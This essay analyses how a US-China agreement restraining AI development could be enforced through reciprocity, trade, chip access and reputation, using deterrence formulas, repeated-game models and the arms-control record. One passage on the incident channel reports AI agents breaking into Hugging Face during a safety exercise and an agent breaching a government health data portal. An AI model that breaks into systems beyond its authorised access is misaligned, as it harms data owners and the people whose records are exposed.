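# Enforcing AI agreements without a world authority: reciprocity, trade, chip access and reputation

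## Enforcement when no authority stands above states

Decentralized enforcement is how states hold one another to an agreement when no court or police force stands above them. The signatories watch for violations, decide for themselves whether one has occurred, and impose any penalty. Most international law works like this, including arms control, and an agreement to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would too. Such an agreement might cap the computing power developers may use to train a model, forbid some military uses, or oblige governments to warn each other about accidents. It would matter most between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. As of late November 2026, they have a dialogue and a spoken understanding about AI, but no treaty.

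The United Nations comes closest to an authority that could compel a state. Its Security Council can order sanctions or authorize force, and its orders bind every member, but the United States and China each hold a permanent seat and can veto any order aimed at themselves. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and it depends on the Security Council to enforce its judgments. In 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 arbitral ruling against its claims in the South China Sea and kept its outposts there. Other states could in principle use war to compel either country, but both could respond with nuclear weapons.

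A new AI body would run into the same problem, because its members would have to supply whatever force it had. The United States and China also disagree about whether they want one. At the November 2026 Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position that a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Under that arrangement, China could still veto attempts to compel it.

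### What enforcement can still mean

An agreement can hold without a higher authority if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it given what the others will do if it does not. Members can try to deter violations by threatening a penalty large enough that no one finds a violation worthwhile. They can also restore the balance after a violation. Under World Trade Organization rules, for example, a country that wins a trade dispute may raise its own tariffs only enough to match the harm it suffered. Finally, members can deny a potential violator the means to break the agreement, as nuclear suppliers do when they refuse to export enrichment equipment.

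States have four main tools for these jobs in the case of AI. They can match a rival's conduct, make trade conditional on restraint, do the same with access to the specialized chips that train and run AI models, or rely on the damage that a broken promise does to a state's reputation. One tool can serve several purposes, as when withholding chips from a violator both punishes it and slows it down. Matching is the most awkward of the four, because if one side trains a forbidden model and the other responds by training its own, that restores the balance between them but abandons the restraint they agreed to. Matching therefore protects an agreement mainly when the threat of it deters violations.

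### Joining and complying, seeing and responding

States need separate incentives to join an agreement and to keep its terms, and these can work against each other. Heavy penalties for members who cheat give a hesitant state a reason not to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had trouble with both participation and compliance. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and built nuclear weapons without breaking it. North Korea joined, cheated, and announced its withdrawal in 2003 under a clause that lets members leave on three months' notice. If an AI agreement punished only its members, states could avoid the penalties by staying out or leaving, so the agreement would also need to penalize non-members or reward members.

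North Korea also shows the gap between detecting a violation and responding to it. In 1992, international inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, after fourteen years of negotiation, inducements and pressure. Better monitoring in 1992 would have added little, since the other states already knew enough to act but could not agree on an action that worked.

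### The deterrence condition

A government weighing a violation can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. Call the gain *G*, the loss that the other parties would inflict *L*, and the chance that they catch the violation and punish it *p*. The threat deters if

*p* × *L* > *G*

The chance *p* is the chance that the others detect the violation times the chance that they act once they detect it.

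Suppose a state would gain $10 billion from a single training run above an agreed cap and lose $30 billion in trade if its partners punished it. If the partners would detect such a run 60% of the time and punish half the runs they detected, *p* is 0.3 and the expected loss is $9 billion, so the state violates the cap. If they punished 80% of the runs they detected, *p* would rise to 0.48 and the expected loss to $14.4 billion, and the state would comply. To get the same expected loss through better monitoring alone, while still punishing only half the runs they detected, the partners would have to detect 96% of violations.

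This assumes that the violator keeps its gain even when punished. If the partners could also take the gain away, the state's expected gain would be 7 (a 70% chance of keeping 10), less than its expected loss of 9, so even the irresolute partners would deter it. False alarms weaken deterrence. Suppose the more resolute partners would wrongly punish a compliant state 20% of the time. A compliant state would then have an expected loss of 6, so violating would add only 8.4, which is less than the gain of 10.

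The gain in this example arrives once, but a lead in AI might last. If the lead is worth 10 every year from now on, its value today is 200 at a 5% discount rate. A penalty of 30 a year for three years is worth about 82, so the state would violate even if punishment were certain. With certain punishment, the penalty would have to last nine years to outweigh the lead. With *p* at 0.3, even a permanent penalty would be worth only 180 in expectation, less than the 200 from the lead.

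A state that has secured its lead may even be strong enough to make the others drop the penalty. This is why a state might attempt a breakout, a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limit, made to gain a lead before others can respond. Enforcement therefore depends on the response window, the time in which the other parties can still respond before the lead is secure.

Whether a lead in AI would last is disputed. If rivals could catch up within a year, the gain would shrink back to about 10 and an ordinary trade penalty could be enough. But governments act on what they believe, and Trump at least talks as if the prize were permanent. He told reporters on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A press-conference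 line is weak evidence of what a government would do, and in the same remarks he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards. But a leader who took the line literally would see no limit to *G*, so no penalty would be large enough.

Denial helps in this case because it lowers the expected gain from a breakout. If a shortage of chips cuts the chance that a breakout succeeds to *q*, the expected gain falls to *q* × *G*. If the lead is worth 200 and the penalty is certain and worth 82, denial has to push *q* below about 41% to deter a breakout. If the chance of punishment is only 30%, *q* has to fall below about 12%.

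### Five questions for any tool

The hard case is a determined major power, meaning a state with a large economy and its own AI industry that expects a large gain from breaking the agreement and will bear high costs for it. The United States and China both have the economy and the industry. Whether either would be determined depends on what the agreement forbids and on who is in office. Five questions, most of them about a term in the condition above, help to judge whether a tool could hold such a state:

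- Is the violation seen in time? Detection after the lead is secure counts for little, however reliable it is.
- Does the penalty bite before the gain is secured? Tariffs take effect in weeks but may take years to hurt. Withheld chips hurt only once the target needs more than it has already stockpiled.
- Will the punisher carry out the penalty at its own cost? A state that cuts off trade loses the trade as well, and its own exporters will object. A threat that the target doesn't believe adds nothing to *p*.
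- Can the target substitute or retaliate? Trump himself acknowledged in November, Global Times reported, that China will develop its own advanced chips if the United States refuses to supply them. China also supplies rare-earth minerals that American industry needs, and it has restricted their export.
- Does returning to compliance bring relief? If the penalty stays in place whatever the target does next, a state that has already violated has no reason to stop.

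A tool that does badly on one of these may still help when combined with another tool. A tool that would fail against China or the United States may be enough to make a smaller state with no chip industry comply.

### The US-China dialogue in late 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026. The previous round was in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. The first session was held in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That setting could make it easier to link tariffs to conduct on AI later, though neither government has proposed doing so.

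Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced the only written terms. China's official list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), devotes one of its eight items to AI. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "SI" instead of "AI". Neither passage limits what a country may build or provides for monitoring or penalties.

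The incident channel bears on detection only narrowly. Its most obvious use is to keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, the false-alarm problem again. Such accidents now happen. VOA's report on the planned channel described how nearly 700 AI agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and how Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

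Much about the channel remains undecided. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that no one had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without the domestic rules, a government might have no information to share.

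On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American aims for the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

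The evidence for this understanding is thin. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* noted that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also not defined a military decision or said how much human involvement would be enough.

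In the deterrence condition, *p* is close to zero here, so the understanding will hold only if neither side gains much by breaking it. The gain may be small where a machine could start a war, because commanders have their own reasons to distrust it. Xi and Joe Biden set a precedent in 2024 by agreeing that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, although little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The gain from delegating ordinary battlefield decisions is probably larger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A state that wants such speed has something to gain by removing human approval, and an outside observer would struggle to tell from a weapon's behaviour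 whether a person had approved its use.

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, and a tighter rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Neither the September texts nor Bessent's account of the November understanding ties these restrictions to any Chinese promise about AI, so China cannot get them eased by showing restraint.

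The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue opens") that the two governments had confirmed the next round of talks for 27 November. Expectations are modest. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up.

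The most specific agenda came from a social-media account affiliated with Chinese state television, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"). It listed common definitions of serious risk, then the details of notification: which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what should happen if it fails to report. None of the official texts from September or November contains anything similar on failure to report.

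## When tit-for-tat can sustain restraint

Under tit-for-tat, a party that deals repeatedly with another cooperates at first, then does whatever the other did in the previous round. For AI, a state would keep its training runs under an agreed cap as long as its rival did, and exceed the cap once the rival had. The state needs no allies or hold over anyone's trade, only an AI industry able to race. Game theorists have studied threats like this since the 1950s, mostly through a game called the prisoner's dilemma, and have found fairly exact conditions under which they deter, though it is less clear that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.

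### The payoffs of racing and restraint

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to pause frontier AI development or to advance. Each values its own survival at 1 and control over the technology at 4. A country that advances alone gets all of the control, and if both do the same thing they split it. The probability of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

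A successful breakout is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives the other two payoffs. Each cell shows what a country gets from its own choice (row) given its rival's (column):

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | *C* = 2.5 (mutual restraint) | *S* = 0.6 (waiting while the rival races) |
| **Race** | *T* = 3.2 (breakout) | *R* = 1.0 (mutual race) |

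Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the structure, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

### How much the future has to matter

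In Gan's model, the countries play only once. If the same two countries play repeatedly, one that breaks out today can lose the other's restraint in the next round. How much that loss matters to a government depends on its discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on a payoff one round later.

Take the harshest response: after any violation, the other side races forever. A country that keeps the agreement gets *C* in every round. A country that breaks it gets *T* once and *R* from then on. Keeping it pays if

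*C*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δR*/(1 − *δ*)

which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32

Tit-for-tat is more lenient. A country can break the agreement once, sit through one round of retaliation while it pauses again, and then return to mutual restraint. That costs it *C* − *S* in the following round, so restraint holds only if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*C* − *S*) = 0.7/1.9 ≈ 0.37

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same comparison with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The threshold is 1/2 for permanent punishment and 2/3 for tit-for-tat, which is higher because tit-for-tat punishes for only one round.

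Meeting a threshold of 0.32 or 0.37, which looks easy, only makes restraint possible. Mutual racing is also stable at any discount factor, because neither side gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to race. The same is true of mutual defection in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against AI. Repeated play can even worsen the competition, as Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which starts from a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. He thinks that a growing risk of catastrophe could still create conditions for cooperation.

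### When the violation stays hidden

Both thresholds assume that each side sees the other's move before the next round. Suppose instead that a violation stays hidden for *k* rounds. The violator collects *T* for all of them before the racing starts, and permanent punishment deters only if

*δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.32

*δ* has to be at least 0.56 with a lag of two rounds, 0.75 with four, and 0.91 with twelve.

If a round lasts three months, a government that discounts the future at 5% a year has a quarterly *δ* of about 0.988, and the agreement would hold even if violations stayed hidden for twenty years. Ordinary impatience therefore wouldn't break the agreement, but *δ* also has to include the chance that the game continues, since a catastrophe or a new government could end it. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that it ends, the agreement holds as long as violations are detected within nine quarters.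 At 25% the limit is three quarters, and at 50% it is one.

A determined major power is harder to restrain. If it expects a breakout to bring lasting dominance, so that *T* is 10 instead of 3.2, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.83. With the same 10% chance of the game ending each quarter, the agreement survives a lag of one quarter but not two.

These figures also treat the end of the game as worth the same to everyone, though a violator would hope to be ahead when it ends. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, build this in. Their game ends when one country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each round carries some chance of that. A country that accelerates alone improves its odds of arriving first, but acceleration by either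 side imposes a shared cost on both, which stands for the added risk of disaster. If we leave aside what AI earns along the way, their condition for permanent punishment to work reduces to this:

chance that AGI arrives in a given round < shared cost ÷ expected gain from accelerating alone

If accelerating alone is worth 2 and the shared cost is 1, restraint holds as long as AGI is less than 50% likely to arrive before the rival responds. If the shared cost is only 0.2, the limit is 10%. The model assumes that the rival returns to even odds as soon as it also accelerates, despite the violator's head start. If the head start lasts, the limit is lower. Gan argues that the time available to respond shrinks as computing power grows.

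An agreement can also break down if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Gan's main test case, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", has the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The same argument applies to a pause with a fixed end, unless the two sides still want something from each other afterwards.

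### Whether the threat is credible

The rival also has to expect retaliation, but under tit-for-tat a patient state has a reason not to retaliate. If China violates the agreement once and then pauses again, and both states follow tit-for-tat, the United States races in the next round, China races in the round after that, and the two keep alternating. The United States then gets 3.2 and 0.6 in turn, an average of 1.9 a round. Letting the violation pass would have given it 2.5 a round. Retaliating beats forgiving only if *δ* is below 0.37, but deterring the violation requires *δ* to be above 0.37. So when *δ* is high enough for tit-for-tat to deter a violation, the wronged state does better not to retaliate, and its rival can work this out.

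Permanent racing doesn't have this flaw, since racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But each side would get 1.5 less per round than under restraint, so both would have strong reason to negotiate a return to it. That makes a threat to race forever hard to believe.

False alarms make both rules worse. If one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, permanent punishment ends the agreement. Under tit-for-tat, the mistake sets off the same alternating retaliation, which continues until another mistake breaks the pattern. If each side has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, the first comes after about ten rounds on average. Over a long enough period, two countries playing tit-for-tat spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table, for an average payoff of about 1.8, however rare the mistakes are.

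*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) examines which simple strategies remain best replies to themselves in a repeated game of this type when players occasionally err. Tit-for-tat does not, but always racing, permanent punishment and a rule called win-stay, lose-shift do. Under win-stay, lose-shift, each side repeats its last move if it went well and switches if it went badly, so after a violation both sides race for one round and then pause again. With Gan's payoffs, this rule requires a *δ* of at least 0.7/1.5 ≈ 0.47.

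| Response to a violation | *δ* needed | After one false alarm | Would a patient state carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 0.32 | Permanent race | Yes, unless the two renegotiate |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.37 | Alternating retaliation | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.47 | Restraint resumes after two bad rounds | Yes |

Another fix is to overlook some apparent violations. At a *δ* of 0.9, a one-round breach remains unprofitable as long as the other state answers at least 41% of violations. Missed violations also go unanswered, so if monitors catch only 60% of real breaches, the state has to answer at least 68% of those it sees.

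A third approach keeps tit-for-tat but adds a rule that justified retaliation doesn't count as a new violation. The violator accepts one bad round, and then both sides return to restraint. This fixes the credibility problem at the same threshold of 0.37, but only if the two governments agree on who broke the rules first. The US-China incident channel is far from settling such questions.

### From computer tournaments to states

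Tit-for-tat became well known through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and won. Axelrod published the results and ran a larger tournament with 62 entries. All the entrants knew which program had won the first, yet tit-for-tat won again. It never outscored its opponent in a match, but it accumulated points from mutual cooperation while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

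States face different conditions from Axelrod's programs, which saw every move correctly and tried to maximize a total across dozens of opponents. The United States has one main rival in AI, and tit-for-tat, which never beats its opponent, is a poor fit for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of that rival. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), by Axelrod and Robert Keohane, lists conditions that help: shared interests, a long future together, and few players. A US-China pause would have few players and, as Gan argues, a large shared stake, but it is uncertain whether the two countries' future together would be long enough.

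Keohane's *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986) distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of roughly equal value in a strict sequence, as tit-for-tat requires. In diffuse reciprocity, members of a group follow a common standard and expect things to even out over time, without tracking each exchange. Diffuse reciprocity copes better with false alarms, because no single event requires a response, but it needs trust that Washington and Beijing don't have. Specific reciprocity needs an agreed measure of equal value. Nuclear negotiators could count warheads, but for AI it isn't obvious what American step would match, say, a Chinese training run 20% over the cap, because the two countries' chips and algorithms differ.

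### Hard bargaining and shallow treaties

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon argues that when the sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. The longer the deal will last, the more its exact terms matter, and the more reason each side has to hold out for better ones.

Suppose the United States and China are choosing between two versions of an AI agreement. One gives the United States 2.9 a round and China 2.1, and the other reverses this. Until they agree, both race and get 1.0 a round. A side that gives in immediately gets 2.1 every round. Holding out for *n* rounds and then winning the better version is better if *δ*ⁿ is at least 1.1/1.9, or about 0.58. With a *δ* of 0.5, it isn't worth holding out for even one round. With a *δ* of 0.9, it is worth holding out for up to five rounds,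 and with 0.95, up to ten. Both sides can reason this way, so the patience that would sustain an agreement can also delay it for years.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raise a different worry in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Because states keep most of their treaties, some scholars had concluded that enforcement matters less than clear rules and help for states that struggle to comply. Downs and his co-authors reply that states mostly sign treaties asking them to do little more than they would have done anyway, and such treaties need no enforcement because nobody is tempted to break them. When a treaty requires a larger change, states gain more by cheating, so the punishment has to be larger too.

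The November 2026 understanding on military decisions may be shallow in this sense. A cap on frontier training would be deep, since companies in both countries are trying to do what it would forbid.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Reciprocal threats are needed only if a state gains more from a breakout than from mutual restraint (*T* > *C*). Otherwise, states need only reassurance that others will hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this second case applies to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They call it a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and will race only if they expect others to.

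Katzke and Futerman argue that racing looks dangerous on the same assumptions that seem to justify it. Advocates of racing say that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished, and losing control of the system would threaten even the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states need a way to verify each other's restraint more than they need a way to punish. They also assume that states seek security rather than dominance. A government that wants dominance for its own sake, and thinks it can get it safely, still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

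Under Gan's formulas, if the chance of catastrophe from a lone breakout rises from 20% to above 34%, *T* drops below *C* and the game becomes a trust dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives a lower threshold for a government that sees catastrophe as far worse than losing the race. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that mutual restraint is stable even in a single round when the shared cost exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone.

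Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, map the possibilities more fully. Their two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing brings a 15% risk of losing control of it. The outcome depends on the size of the frontrunner's lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how costly a loss of control would be compared with a safe win. They find four "strategic worlds":

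- In Safe Harmony, the cost of losing control is so high that both states pause without needing any assurance.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise.
- In Preemption, the fear of being beaten outweighs the fear of catastrophe, and both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses whatever happens, and the laggard races to overtake it.

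Their formulas imply that for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, mutual restraint becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below that ratio the states are in Preemption, between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in Trust, and above that they are in Safe Harmony. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be sure that sprinting would win.

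In the Trust world, matching mainly reassures the other side that it can pause safely. In Preemption, matching has to deter the other side from racing, so the earlier conditions on patience and detection apply. In Subversion, matching fails because the frontrunner would rather keep pausing than race in response. If the frontrunner would win an even race 88% of the time, Subversion occurs when costs are about 1.4 to 3.6 times the value of winning.

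The same weakness appears in Gan's game, because fear of the technology makes restraint more attractive but can also remove the threat that protects it. If mutual racing carried a catastrophe risk above about 53%, instead of 40%, waiting would be better than racing back (*S* > *R*). The threat to match a breakout would then not be credible, while a lone breakout could still look attractive. In Gan's takeoff scenario, where a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather wait than answer a breakout.

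Roussel and colleagues think that rising concern about AI is moving the world towards a stable moratorium. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government safety institutes. These show growing worry, but not that any government considers a loss of control worse than losing to a rival. The 15% risk is their own reading of expert surveys. If the risk is 5% instead, the boundary for stable restraint between equals rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. The paper is a preprint, its game lasts a single round, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

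I put more weight on the general finding than on any of the numbers. The kind of game depends on what governments believe about the danger, and the two governments may believe different things. Trump's November remark about winning, taken literally, would mean at least one of them is playing Preemption.

### Suspension and countermeasures in law

International law allows similar responses. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend the treaty, which is close to tit-for-tat, or end it, which is close to permanent punishment. If the treaty has more parties, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes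 every party's position. This rule suits arms control, where one cheater can endanger all the others.

A state can also take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that the law permits in response to another state's violation. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. A countermeasure must aim to make the violator comply, be proportionate to the injury, and be reversible as far as possible. It must stop once the violator complies, and it can't involve force. The violator has no right to retaliate against a lawful countermeasure, so the law includes the fix to tit-for-tat described above. But a state that acts on a false alarm becomes a violator itself, and a court usually won't settle the dispute in time.

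The law also favours waiting until a breach has occurred. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had ended a dam treaty with Czechoslovakia too early, because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the Danube, the act that breached the treaty. By that standard, building a data centre big enough for a forbidden training run wouldn't justify suspending an AI agreement unless the agreement also banned the construction. Drafters who want to allow an earlier response would have to ban such preparatory steps in the text.

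### The arms-control record

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In 1983, US satellites spotted a large radar at a site near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States called it a violation but stayed in the treaty and built no matching radar. It later made the radar's removal a condition for concluding a new treaty on strategic weapons, which Moscow wanted. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. This is the clearest case of a violator returning to compliance. It happened mainly because the United States tied the radar to another deal, though a reforming leadership in Moscow also helped.

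The treaty ended instead because the United States wanted to build missile defences. It withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that had never entered into force. This mild response did not change US policy. The threat of retaliation could not keep a major power in the treaty once it had decided it was better off without the limit.

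The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later deployed the missile. In February 2019 the United States declared a material breach, suspended its obligations and gave notice that it would leave. Russia suspended its own obligations the next day, and the treaty ended that August. Within three weeks the United States had tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Each side matched the other, as tit-for-tat requires, but the American response came almost five years after the accusation and left both sides free to build the missiles the treaty had banned. The United States also had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many such missiles.

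The U.S. response to Russia's suspension of New START comes closest to the measured retaliation that the theory recommends. The 2010 treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the limits. The United States responded in kind by withholding data and notifications that the treaty required. It called these steps countermeasures and said it would reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

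Russia did not return, but the limits outlasted the inspections. Both governments said that they still observed them, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). According to *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report carried by the radio station WHEE, Washington had accused Russia of violating the treaty's inspection rules but never of exceeding its limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told ABC that the binding limits had held back a Russian build-up and that American intelligence could check on Russia without inspections. Downs and his co-authors would ask whether either side had wanted many more deployed warheads in those years, because if neither did, the limits held because they required little restraint.

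Two features of the nuclear case apply poorly to AI. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see what a data centre is training. And a few hundred extra warheads would not have let Russia disarm the United States, so a late response was good enough, which is less likely to be true for AI.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its end looks like Fearon's bargaining problem. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea, but according to Putin's foreign policy aide, Washington never formally replied. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control now had to include China, which refused because its arsenal is much smaller. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When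 the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

In November, Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Trump, Xi and Putin had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement all three can keep to without giving up any warheads.

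## How much time there is to answer a secret AI advance

A mutual pause on AI development depends on each side's threat to restart. If one country breaks the pause, the other resumes development, and the violator ends up in the race both had agreed to avoid. This threat deters violations only if the wronged country can restart while it can still stay ahead or catch up. A late response was good enough under New START, but a secret AI programme might determine much of the race's outcome within a year.

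Arms controllers have long worried about having enough time to respond to cheating. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, which treated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. His model, which supplied the payoffs for tit-for-tat above, quantifies the time available.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead

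The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. AI capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's advances. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

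Suppose the gap is 100 units. A follower that keeps pace from six months behind covers 16.7 units a month. If 80% of that comes from diffusion, it gets 13.3 units that way and 3.4 from its own research. Now the leader stops. Once the follower has closed half the gap, diffusion yields half as much, and it covers 10 units a month. Just before it draws level it covers little more than 3.4. Catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead. In general, if the follower's own research covers *a* units a month, diffusion closes a share *f* of the gap each month and the gap starts at *g*, the follower catches up after

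ln(1 + *fg*/*a*) / *f* months

However, Gan takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and calculates from them that the follower must get 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. The leader could then match the pace of the follower's own research with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China almost certainly has more compute than that, so either its research is much less productive per chip or the true catch-up time is shorter than 12 months.

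### Why the window shrinks during a pause

During a mutual pause, the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same because neither side trains stronger ones. But the follower could close that gap faster the longer the pause lasts, and comparing the models wouldn't reveal this. The calculation assumes that both sides keep adding chips, that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. A follower that breaks out one year into the pause has twice the capacity for its own research and catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

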